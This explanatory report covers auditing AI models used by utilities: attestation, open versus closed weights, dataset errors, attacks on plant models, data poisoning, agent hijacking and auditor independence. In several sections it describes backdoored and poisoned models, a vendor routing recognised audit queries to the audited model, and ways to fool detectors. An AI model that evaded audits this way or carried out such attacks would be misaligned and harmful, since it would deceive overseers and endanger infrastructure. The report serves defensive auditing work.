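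Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can both establish that a particular model earned a particular score on an agreed test, but not that the test is a good one. The enclave's signature or the proof would be just as valid if all the contamination events in the test were altered copies of one storm, or if the scoring rule rewarded random guesses. A model with a backdoor could also pass.

### Is the audited model the one in service?

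When the model runs on the operator's own computers, the auditor can calculate the hash of the model file there and compare it with the hash of the audited file. If they match, the files are almost certainly identical. The auditor should do the same for the alarm threshold, the muting settings and the software that prepares the sensor readings. A mismatch needs investigation but may be harmless, because converting a model to another file format changes its hash. Even if the files match, the running program may have loaded a different one.

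Attestation can show that the model in service is the one that was audited. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the model in service also runs in an enclave, which stops if the model's hash differs from that of the audited model. The enclave signs each answer together with the question, the hash and the audit score. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to prove that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that signs a model's outputs to tie them to specific weights. Old controllers at a pumping station are unlikely to have the hardware for this, so a utility might have to run the model on a separate computer.

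Another approach is to record the system's activity and check it later. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, proposes capturing network traffic and committing to the records with hashes, so that any later change can be detected. The checker then repeats a random sample of the calculations on isolated machines and compares the results. MIRI would keep zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative for when they mature. If 1% of the recorded answers were ones the audited model would not have given, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of revealing that another model had been substituted, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests.

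An auditor who can only send queries to a vendor's cloud service can check whether the model has changed by saving its responses to a fixed set of inputs during the audit, then sending the same inputs months later and comparing the responses. A fault detector should normally return the same numbers, apart from rounding. Language models often vary their answers, so the auditor has to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer appears. For example, if a control-room assistant recommended the right valve in 900 of 1,000 runs during the audit and 850 of 1,000 now, the difference of 5 percentage points is about 3.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 runs each time, the same difference would be about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

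Matching outputs are weaker evidence than matching hashes because two models can agree on the tested inputs and differ on others. A vendor could also recognise the repeated questions and send them to the audited version, much as Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test. The auditor can make this harder by varying the order and timing of the questions and sending them through the operator's ordinary account, mixed with the operator's daily traffic.

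## Does publishing weights, code and data make a system easier to audit?

An auditor needs the owner's consent to see confidential material unless a regulator or court can compel disclosure. Once a developer publishes material, anyone can examine it for as long as they like, without asking for consent, agreeing on a list of questions or letting the developer redact the findings. How much they can learn depends on what the release contains. The table shows this for the water works' contamination model, with each row adding to the one above.

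| What the developer or operator publishes | What an outsider could find out |
|---|---|
| Weights, with the code to run them | How the model responds to any set of readings and, if it is small enough, whether it gives a warning for every reading in a stated range |
| Training code | How the developer filtered the data, and whether information from the test could have leaked into training |
| Training data | Whether the recordings include floods, and whether anyone mislabelled a contamination event |
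| Plant data and test results | How often the model missed real events at that plant, and whether the reported scores are correct |

An outsider with the weights, training code and training data could also retrain the model and compare the result with the published version. This is a weak check. Even developers struggle to repeat their own training exactly, so a different result would not prove that the developer had left something out.

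### How much "open" models withhold

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, released a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. A system qualifies only if the developer publishes its weights, the complete code used to train and run it, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must release any training data they are free to share, and say where to get data that is public or for sale. They need only describe data they cannot share, such as patients' records.

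The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends this exemption in its answers to common questions, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Some critics consider full access to the training data essential for transparency and security, but the OSI replies that requiring it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields such as medicine. It argues that a hospital with a good description of the training data could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomes the definition but describes the data-sharing requirements as still contentious.

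Under this definition, a waterworks model could probably count as open source even if its sensor recordings stayed secret. An outsider might learn that the recordings covered three winters, but could not check whether staff had labelled the contamination events correctly.

Many models that people call open do not meet even this standard. When volunteers tried out the definition, five models passed, including T5 from Google and OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

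*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Of the five companies that had released the weights of their flagship model, only IBM met all the indicators on the properties of its training data, such as its size, languages and whether a third party had access to it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size, and AI21 Labs disclosed none of these properties. IBM was also the only company to release code that lets others train and run its model.

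Among the five companies with open weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100, while the other three averaged 30. Writer, which keeps its weights private, scored 72. An auditor might therefore learn more about training from a well-documented closed model than from a poorly documented open one, though less about the model's internal workings.

The index covers flagship general-purpose models, so it provides little evidence of how open suppliers of pump monitors are. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports, so the researchers searched for the two companies' disclosures and may have missed some.

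### What outsiders gain

Publishing a model's weights lets other people repeat tests on it. Goyal and colleagues needed access to the hidden layers of four language models for their lie detection experiment, and they had it because the weights were downloadable. Another team can run the same models and try a better probe. Much of the research on interpreting models' internals depends on downloadable weights, although a method that works on these models may fail on others.

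A downloaded model also stays the same until its user replaces it. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and Meta, had not disclosed how they number and retire versions. A utility with its own copy does not rely on the company to announce changes. But the copy also keeps its faults until the utility installs a newer version.

Publishing weights, code and data also lets more people examine a system. If each examiner independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular fault, the chance that at least one of 30 examiners notices it is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. But examiners who use the same flawed data or software may all miss the same fault, as happened with one popular public dataset.

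### The errors in CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created the CICIDS2017 dataset to help researchers build intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. It contains five days of traffic from a simulated computer network, with ordinary activity and 14 kinds of attack. A utility might buy a detector that its vendor had tested on this data, even though the simulated network was not a plant's control network.

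The institute published the raw recordings and a table of about 2.8 million "flows", each meant to represent one connection between two computers. It also published the source code of the tool that turned the recordings into flows. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined all of this material and reported their findings in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021).

The tool ended a flow as soon as either computer signalled that it had finished sending, but a connection normally closes only when both have done so. The leftover packets became separate flows with the same label as the original connection. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

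The institute had also labelled flows as attacks based on the computers' addresses and the time, without checking what the flows contained. Many flows labelled as attacks therefore didn't contain one. For example, when infected computers tried to contact the machine controlling them, it rejected two out of three attempts, but these were still labelled as attacks.

Engelen and colleagues repaired the tool, rebuilt the flows from the raw recordings, and relabelled attacks that had sent no data. They then trained and tested a standard classifier on the original and corrected versions.

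| Attack | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Guessing website passwords | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Injecting scripts into web pages | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Injecting database commands | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

On the original data, the classifier had learned to recognise failed connections rather than botnet traffic. Checking only overall accuracy would not have revealed this, because harmless traffic and a few common attacks dominate the dataset and accuracy was 99% on both versions. The two injection attacks have too few flows for reliable scores.

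The higher scores do not prove the new labels are better for every purpose. Engelen and colleagues counted rejected botnet connections as harmless in these tests, because a detector that examines each flow separately cannot tell that they belong to an attack. A utility might want to count them as attacks, since a computer that keeps trying to reach a botnet is infected even if its connections are rejected. Before relying on a detector's score, an auditor should therefore check which traffic is labelled as an attack in the test data.

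Other teams found more problems. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports misordered packets, duplicated packets and unlabelled attacks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the work to a successor dataset in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. *Network Intrusion Detection* describes a different tool for rebuilding the flows. The tool improved the scores of every algorithm its developers tested.

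A written description of the data would probably not have exposed these errors. The attack times on the dataset's web page were imprecise, and Engelen and colleagues had to adjust them to reproduce the labels. They also needed the recordings and the tool's code. This is a good argument for publishing more than the OSI's definition requires.

But publication did not lead to a quick correction. Researchers used the dataset for years, mostly taking it at face value, and many changed it in their own ways. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers were testing on different interpretations of the same data, and that some had left out whole types of attack. Even the corrected release contained duplicates and contradictory labels that had to be removed for the experiments in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). An auditor comparing two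 detectors needs to know exactly which version of the dataset each vendor used.

### Heartbleed and xz

One of the attacks in CICIDS2017 exploits Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used for encryption. An attacker could send a short message, claim it was much longer and ask for it back. The server would return up to 64 kilobytes from its memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty version in March 2012. Anyone could read the code, but nobody reported the fault until April 2014, when a Google engineer and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, so it had little money to pay anyone to look for faults.

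The flaw in xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz for more than two years, became a maintainer and planted a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning about five weeks after the first compromised release, which most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted.

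Freund did not need anyone's permission to investigate, which supports the case for openness. But the attacker had put the script that activated the backdoor only in the release packages, not in the public code repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository could have missed the backdoor.

With AI, a developer could similarly publish training code that did not produce the published weights. This mismatch would be harder to detect than in ordinary software, which programmers can often rebuild from its source and compare with the released files. Retraining a model is a much weaker check. People also cannot read weights as Freund read the scripts, and a planted backdoor may go undetected even with full access. The record of open-source software therefore supports publishing code and data more strongly than it supports publishing weights.

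### Limits of a published model

Outsiders who examine a published model do not see the plant that uses it. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that AI failures also come from data collection and from how engineers connect different systems. Suppose a utility builds its contamination alarm on a public model that hundreds of researchers have studied. Examining the weights would not reveal whether the integrator's software converts flow readings into the wrong units or the operator mutes repeated warnings for too long.

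An integrator may also fine-tune the public model on the utility's records or compress it to run on local hardware. Both change the model, so the original's test results may no longer apply, as with the compressed version of Llama 3.1 in the enclave experiment. But an auditor who has the original can run the same tests on both versions and investigate the differences.

An auditor examining a plant's AI model first has to find out which original model it was derived from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) combines download records from Hugging Face with information on which models derive from others. The information on derivation could help auditors trace a model's origin, but a large number of downloads does not mean that anyone has examined the model.

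### Public plant data and hidden tests

SWaT is a small working water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. Its best-known recordings cover 11 days, and researchers carried out 36 attacks during four of them. Other researchers can request the recordings, and this access helped outsiders expose the flaw in point adjustment described earlier.

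Utilities can hardly let researchers attack a plant that supplies a city, so SWaT provides evidence that is difficult to get elsewhere. But it includes only 36 attacks. Even if these were independent, catching them all would show, with 95% confidence, only that a detector misses at most about 8% of such attacks. The detector might also perform differently at a larger plant with other pumps and sensors.

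A public test becomes less useful once developers train on it. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) concerns models that train on a large collection of recordings and then forecast series they were not trained on. Developers often take training data from the same public archives as the tests. In direct leakage, the training data include the test series itself. In indirect leakage, they include a closely related series, such as readings from another sensor that recorded the same weather on the same days. Removing the water works' own recordings from the training data would therefore not prevent indirect leakage if the data still included recordings from a neighbouring utility on the same river.

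The effect on scores varies. It was small in that paper's experiments, but the paper warns against treating this as a general rule. In an earlier experiment, researchers retrained the forecasting model Moirai without the benchmark's training data, and it scored worse than the original on most of the affected datasets, especially for forecasts further ahead. Auditors often cannot tell whether a model was trained on benchmark data. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

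One remedy is to use test data newer than the model. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses data from a well-known 2014 forecasting competition and a new set of grid data from 2025. Two of the models' real-world training data ended before the new test period, according to their developers' disclosures. A third model was trained on synthetic data. A water works could likewise test a model on next winter's readings, which no developer can have seen, but it would have to add simulated contamination because none might occur that winter.

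The other remedy is to keep the test secret, as the evaluators did in Google's enclave pilot. This protects against training on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. If the Canadian institute had kept CICIDS2017 secret and returned only scores, vendors might still be getting scores based on its faulty labels.

Hidden tests also lose value with repeated use. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a contamination model to a hidden test of 300 events, and each version has a true miss rate of 5%, so it would miss 15 events on average. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would typically miss only eight or nine, and the vendor could advertise a miss rate of about 3% without improving the model.

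The organisation that runs the test can limit the number of submissions and have a second body check the labels confidentially. It can publish the scoring code and some sample questions from the start. When it replaces the test, it can release the old one so that outsiders can check past results. For an infrastructure audit, this is probably better than a permanently secret test or a public one that vendors can practise on.

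### When confidential access is enough

For one system at one plant, confidential white-box access can give an auditor as much as public release would, if the auditor can run a full copy of the model freely, choose the tests and report failures. Auditing how the model was trained also requires the training code and data. An audit contract can also provide what a release usually lacks, such as alarm settings, logs and interviews with staff. Southern Water's pump model would suit this approach, because few outsiders would be likely to study it even if StormHarvester published it.

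Publication lets other people check the auditor's work. If a single auditor had examined CICIDS2017 in confidence and overlooked the leftover packets, nobody else could have corrected the finding. This benefit is greatest for models and datasets that many utilities share, because one error can affect them all and more people have a reason to look for it. Utilities can get some of the benefit without publishing their own models or plant data if auditors release their test procedures, scoring code and results on a research plant such as SWaT. Other teams could then repeat that part of the audit and look for mistakes.

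## Does publishing them make a system easier to attack?

Publication can help attackers fool the model a plant runs, tamper with open components before a supplier builds them into a product, or use a powerful open model to break into a plant. These risks need different remedies. For example, a water company can keep its contamination model secret, but that will not stop an intruder who uses somebody else's language model.

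### Fooling the plant's own model

An attacker who wants to keep a contamination model from raising an alarm has to find false readings that the model will classify as normal. The weights let the attacker search for them with the same gradient calculation that helps auditors find failures. Suppose a model adds up 100 equally important readings. Changing each reading by one unit in the most harmful direction moves the total by 100 units, but choosing the directions at random typically moves it by only about 10. With the weights, an attacker could therefore move the total just as far with changes about a tenth as large, which operators are less likely to notice.

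Secrecy gives only partial protection. Models that learn the same task from similar data often make similar mistakes, so an attacker can train a substitute model and use it to prepare the false readings. This is called a transfer attack. An attacker who can query the real model can also train a copy on its answers.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares attackers who falsify the temperature data used by models that predict electricity demand. One attacker knew all the model's parameters. The others knew only the general type of model, and either trained a substitute on past records or sent the real model a limited number of queries. They could still push the forecasts up or down. A utility that kept its parameters secret but took temperatures from an outside weather service would therefore still be vulnerable. Comparing the temperatures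 with a second source would help against all these attackers.

Some attackers may need even less information. *HKD-ACPA* (2026) describes an attack on a power grid's AI detector that requires only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs. The attacker trains a substitute on this data and never queries the real detector. Operators should therefore protect old alert logs as well as the model.

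Researchers disagree about how much attackers who lack knowledge of the model matter. *QSTAformer* (2025), a study of models that assess voltage stability, excludes them because it considers them a limited threat to power systems. *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019) focuses on them because a utility's layers of security make the model's parameters hard to steal. The attacker it describes needs only a small part of the voltage and current data. Both positions are reasonable, since an attack without the parameters is harder to carry out but more people could attempt it.

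*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, found that most of these studies also assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the power system. An attacker would need a way to alter the data too, and having the weights does not provide one. The experiments therefore probably overstate what an outsider with only a downloaded model could do, and they suggest that plant data may need more protection than weights.

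### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, so that only the key had to stay secret. Security engineers now apply this principle to many other systems.

Model weights make a poor secret. The owner of a stolen cryptographic key can replace it in minutes, and the old key reveals nothing about the new one. Retraining a model takes longer, and the new model will probably learn much the same patterns, so an attack prepared on the stolen model may still work.

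Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the designers of the waterworks would assume that an attacker has the weights and check that the plant would still be safe. A shut-off with its own protected sensor would meet that test. An auditor could give a red team the weights and see whether the team can cause harm in a replica of the plant.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not require anyone to publish the weights. Secrecy still slows an attacker down, which may matter to a small utility that cannot repair a fault quickly. Secrecy matters more for plant data, because many old industrial controllers obey any command that reaches them. Plants with these controllers do not meet the principle, so keeping their network diagrams secret is a sensible stopgap until the owners replace the equipment.

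### Tampering with open components

A supplier that builds on an open model usually downloads it from a sharing site such as Hugging Face. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. The security company JFrog reported in 2024 that it had found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. The site scans uploads, but in 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged.

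Newer file formats store only a model's weights and cannot hold programs, so a utility can require suppliers to use them. This would not remove a backdoor in the weights. The supplier should also compare the file's hash with one that the developer published somewhere other than the sharing site, since an intruder who controlled that site could replace both the file and its hash. The risk is not just theoretical, because OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, one such site, in 2026. Ordinary software needs similar checks. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that malware campaigns have already affected major open-source packages.

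Attackers can also poison a model's training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably.

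The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest models in the experiment, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text and the documents made up only about 0.00016% of it. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. But the documents taught the models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and to notice. The experiment does not show whether so few documents would be enough for larger models or for subtler behaviour, such as recommending the wrong valve.

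Closed weights do not protect against this attack, because developers of closed models also train on public web pages that outsiders can edit. Publishing a finished dataset lets people read it but not change the developer's copy. Publication may show an attacker which websites to target before the next version, but it also lets outsiders search for suspicious documents. A pump model that learns only from a utility's own recordings would be harder to attack this way, because the attacker would first have to get into the utility's data store. The figure of 250 can't be carried over to such a model, which learns from sensor readings rather than text.

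### Misusing general-purpose models against plants

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that from closed models and other existing tools. An assessor identifies a threat, considers the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had not covered all of these steps.

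NTIA also considered marginal risk in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and prepare to act.

Open models have become much better at hacking since then. In April 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the Chinese model's general capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. In July, British and US government evaluators tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured whether models can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored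 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

By December the UK AI Security Institute had found that a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated corporate networks. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, but anyone can download Kimi. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. The July and December tests differed, so the scores do not measure how fast the gap closed. Corporate networks also differ from the controllers that run a water works, although intruders often reach a plant through its office network. But the 2024 argument that open models add little because they are weak no longer holds for hacking.

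Recent warnings confirm that attackers use AI but are less clear about the role of open weights. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. It attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on somebody else's computers. The NCSC names open models as one cause but does not say what share of the attacks used them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also said none of the weaknesses were new and good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

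The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It warned of campaigns since at least October across several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Its technical details cover ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates AI agents, but not the language models the agents use. The FBI gave no count of incidents, and people still choose the targets, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

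The FBI's warning is therefore better evidence about open code than about open weights. *FBI warns AI can carry out cyberattacks in hours* (Okeke, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found attackers can connect ARTEX to almost any language model, including models with their safeguards removed. Open weights make safeguards easier to remove, but this does not show which models the attackers in the FBI's cases used.

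In a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial firms in September and October. Citing public reports, it says the attacker used an open-source tool with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek offers its models both for download and as an online service, so the case supports restricting weights only if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

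Attacks on power grids also happened before these models existed. In the World Economic Forum article *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, describes a group that attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 and renewable energy systems in Poland in December 2025. Open models probably make less difference to such a group than to criminals who could not otherwise afford skilled hackers. For most utilities, the practical response is the same whichever model an attacker uses. The FBI recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, replacing permanent machine passwords with short-lived ones, and cutting off compromised accounts automatically.

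Publication is also hard to reverse. ARTEX was no longer available on GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted it, after 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. People therefore kept installing the tool after it left the site, though some of them were researchers and legitimate security testers. Downloaded model weights spread in the same way, whereas the supplier of a closed model can block a customer who misuses it.

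### The risks of keeping systems closed

A utility that rents a closed model depends on its supplier to keep the model running. Lee expects a downturn in the AI market and asks what a plant would do if an application became unavailable overnight. He recommends getting commitments from suppliers and keeping the ability to operate without AI. A utility with its own copy of an open model could keep running it if the developer went out of business, but would have to find someone else to maintain it.

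Outages depend more on where a model runs than on whether its weights are public. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) describes technology failures in November that disrupted Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies. Officials attributed most of them to technical problems rather than attacks. If the cloud running a control-room assistant failed, open weights would help only a utility that had already installed a copy on its own computers.

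Closed cloud services also carry the risk of unannounced updates, discussed earlier, but central control lets the supplier repair a serious fault for every customer at once. With open weights, each utility has to learn about the fault and install the repair itself, and the developer may not know who has a copy.

Closed weights also limit who can find and repair faults. Suppose an auditor shows that the contamination model misses a solvent. If only the vendor has the weights and training code, the water works has to wait for the vendor to fix the model or replace the product. If the water works also had them, it could hire another company to retrain the model. A small utility could protect itself without publication by requiring the vendor to leave a copy of the weights and code with a third party, which would give it to the utility if the vendor went out of business or stopped providing repairs.

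*The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that because only a handful of companies supply general-purpose models, a flaw in one model can spread to the systems built on it. Open weights would give utilities a wider choice of companies to run and maintain a model, but if most utilities chose the same model, they would still share its flaws.

### Chinese open-weight models

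Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which complicates the choice for utilities that want to avoid depending on a closed supplier. The two House committees compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei. US network operators bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees consider models even harder to trace, since a supplier can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. They also warn that developers could raise prices or restrict later versions once customers depend on their models.

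The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the coding company Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash, none of which runs a power or water system. The report is therefore stronger evidence of commercial use than of use in plants. A later licence change would not stop a downloaded copy from working, but it could leave the utility without updates.

The Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB issued a *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek*, which covers DeepSeek products on devices that connect to critical information systems. It exempts DeepSeek's open-source language models if they run locally and cannot communicate with the company's servers. NÚKIB was mainly worried about what data DeepSeek collects, how it transmits and handles that data, and its obligations under Chinese law, and running a model locally addresses most of these concerns.

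A local copy could still contain a backdoor or follow bad instructions. NÚKIB's exemption describes the models' source code as open to analysis, but analysing it would not reveal a backdoor in the weights. The exemption is therefore more convincing as protection against data leaks than as proof that the model is safe.

In its evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible than agents based on leading US models to hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect an agent. NIST later judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, potentially more resistant than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist manipulation through prompts.

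American models are also vulnerable to hijacking. NIST analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model. These tests measure resistance to hijacking and would not rule out a backdoor that the developer planted.

For a plant, the permissions operators give a model matter at least as much as its country of origin. The FBI advises that internal AI tools that read untrusted material should be unable to change system settings without human approval. An auditor could check this by planting a harmless false instruction in a maintenance document and seeing what the tool does. The auditor should also confirm that a supposedly local model makes no outside connections.

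Governments may still decide that foreign origin alone is too great a risk. *Trump admin moves to block risky foreign technology from US power grid* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an August order that targets foreign hardware, software and remote-access services and could require operators to isolate or replace existing equipment. If regulators applied the order to AI models, utilities would need to know which model each supplier had used, including any the supplier had renamed.

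### Comparing what to publish

The table shows estimates of what publishing each component would give auditors and attackers. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, because nobody has measured these effects across working plants.

| Component | Gain to auditors | Gain to attackers | Intermediate form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High: they can search for failures, attempt proofs and repeat tests | Moderate for a plant's model; high for a general-purpose model that is good at hacking | Secured access for auditors, with a copy held by a third party in case the vendor fails |
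| Code | High: they can find leaked test data and faulty processing | Moderate: AI can search it for flaws, although defenders can do the same | Public training and scoring code, with plant connections shown only to auditors |
| Training data | High: they can find wrong labels and missing conditions | Moderate: it helps them train a substitute model | A detailed description and a checked sample |
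| Plant data | High for that plant, but lower elsewhere | High: it can reveal the layout, normal readings and weak points | Recordings from a research plant, or old data with identifying details removed |
| Test methods | High: others can repeat the tests and correct them | Low to moderate: attackers learn which conditions nobody tests | Public methods and scoring code, with current test cases kept secret until they are replaced |
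| Audit reports | Moderate: outsiders can examine the reasoning | High while faults remain, then usually low | A redacted report at first and a fuller one after repairs |

The rating for code could change as AI improves. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC expects people to use advanced AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software, because the code is accessible. Defenders benefit too, and the NCSC's head pointed out that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A plant benefits only when it installs the patches, which many plants can do only during planned shutdowns. Publishing code that runs inside a plant is therefore riskier than publishing code that only trains or scores a model.

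Components can also be more dangerous together than separately. An attacker who has only the weights can calculate which readings would fool the model, but may not know which of them would look normal at that plant. An attacker who also has the plant's recordings could rehearse the attack offline until the false readings resembled those of an ordinary day. An operator should consider what is already public before releasing anything else. It can start with the test methods and scoring code and publish more later, but it cannot recall what people have downloaded.

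## Can the auditor and the audit be trusted?

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them comes from a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

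### Changing who pays the auditor

Under the usual arrangement, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while conducting a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often reported readings they had not taken.

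The team chose about half the plants at random and made four changes for them:

- The team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of the findings.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. These visits were called back-checks.
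- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate 52,500.

Late in the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the usual arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspicious. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

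| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual arrangement falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The four changes reduced such false reports by about 80%. The audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

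Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. The worst polluters therefore had more reason to fear an honest report than plants slightly over the limit did.

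### What carries over to AI

Many AI audits have the same weakness as Gujarat's usual arrangement. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that developers of advanced models largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. *FLARE-AI* (2026) does not count evaluation under contract as third-party work. By that standard, an audit is not independent if a water company hires the auditor itself.

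Duflo and colleagues warn that their results, including the 80% figure, may not apply to other sectors, and they tested the four changes only as a package. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor, and if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, because the pollution they reported rose sharply when the bonuses began.

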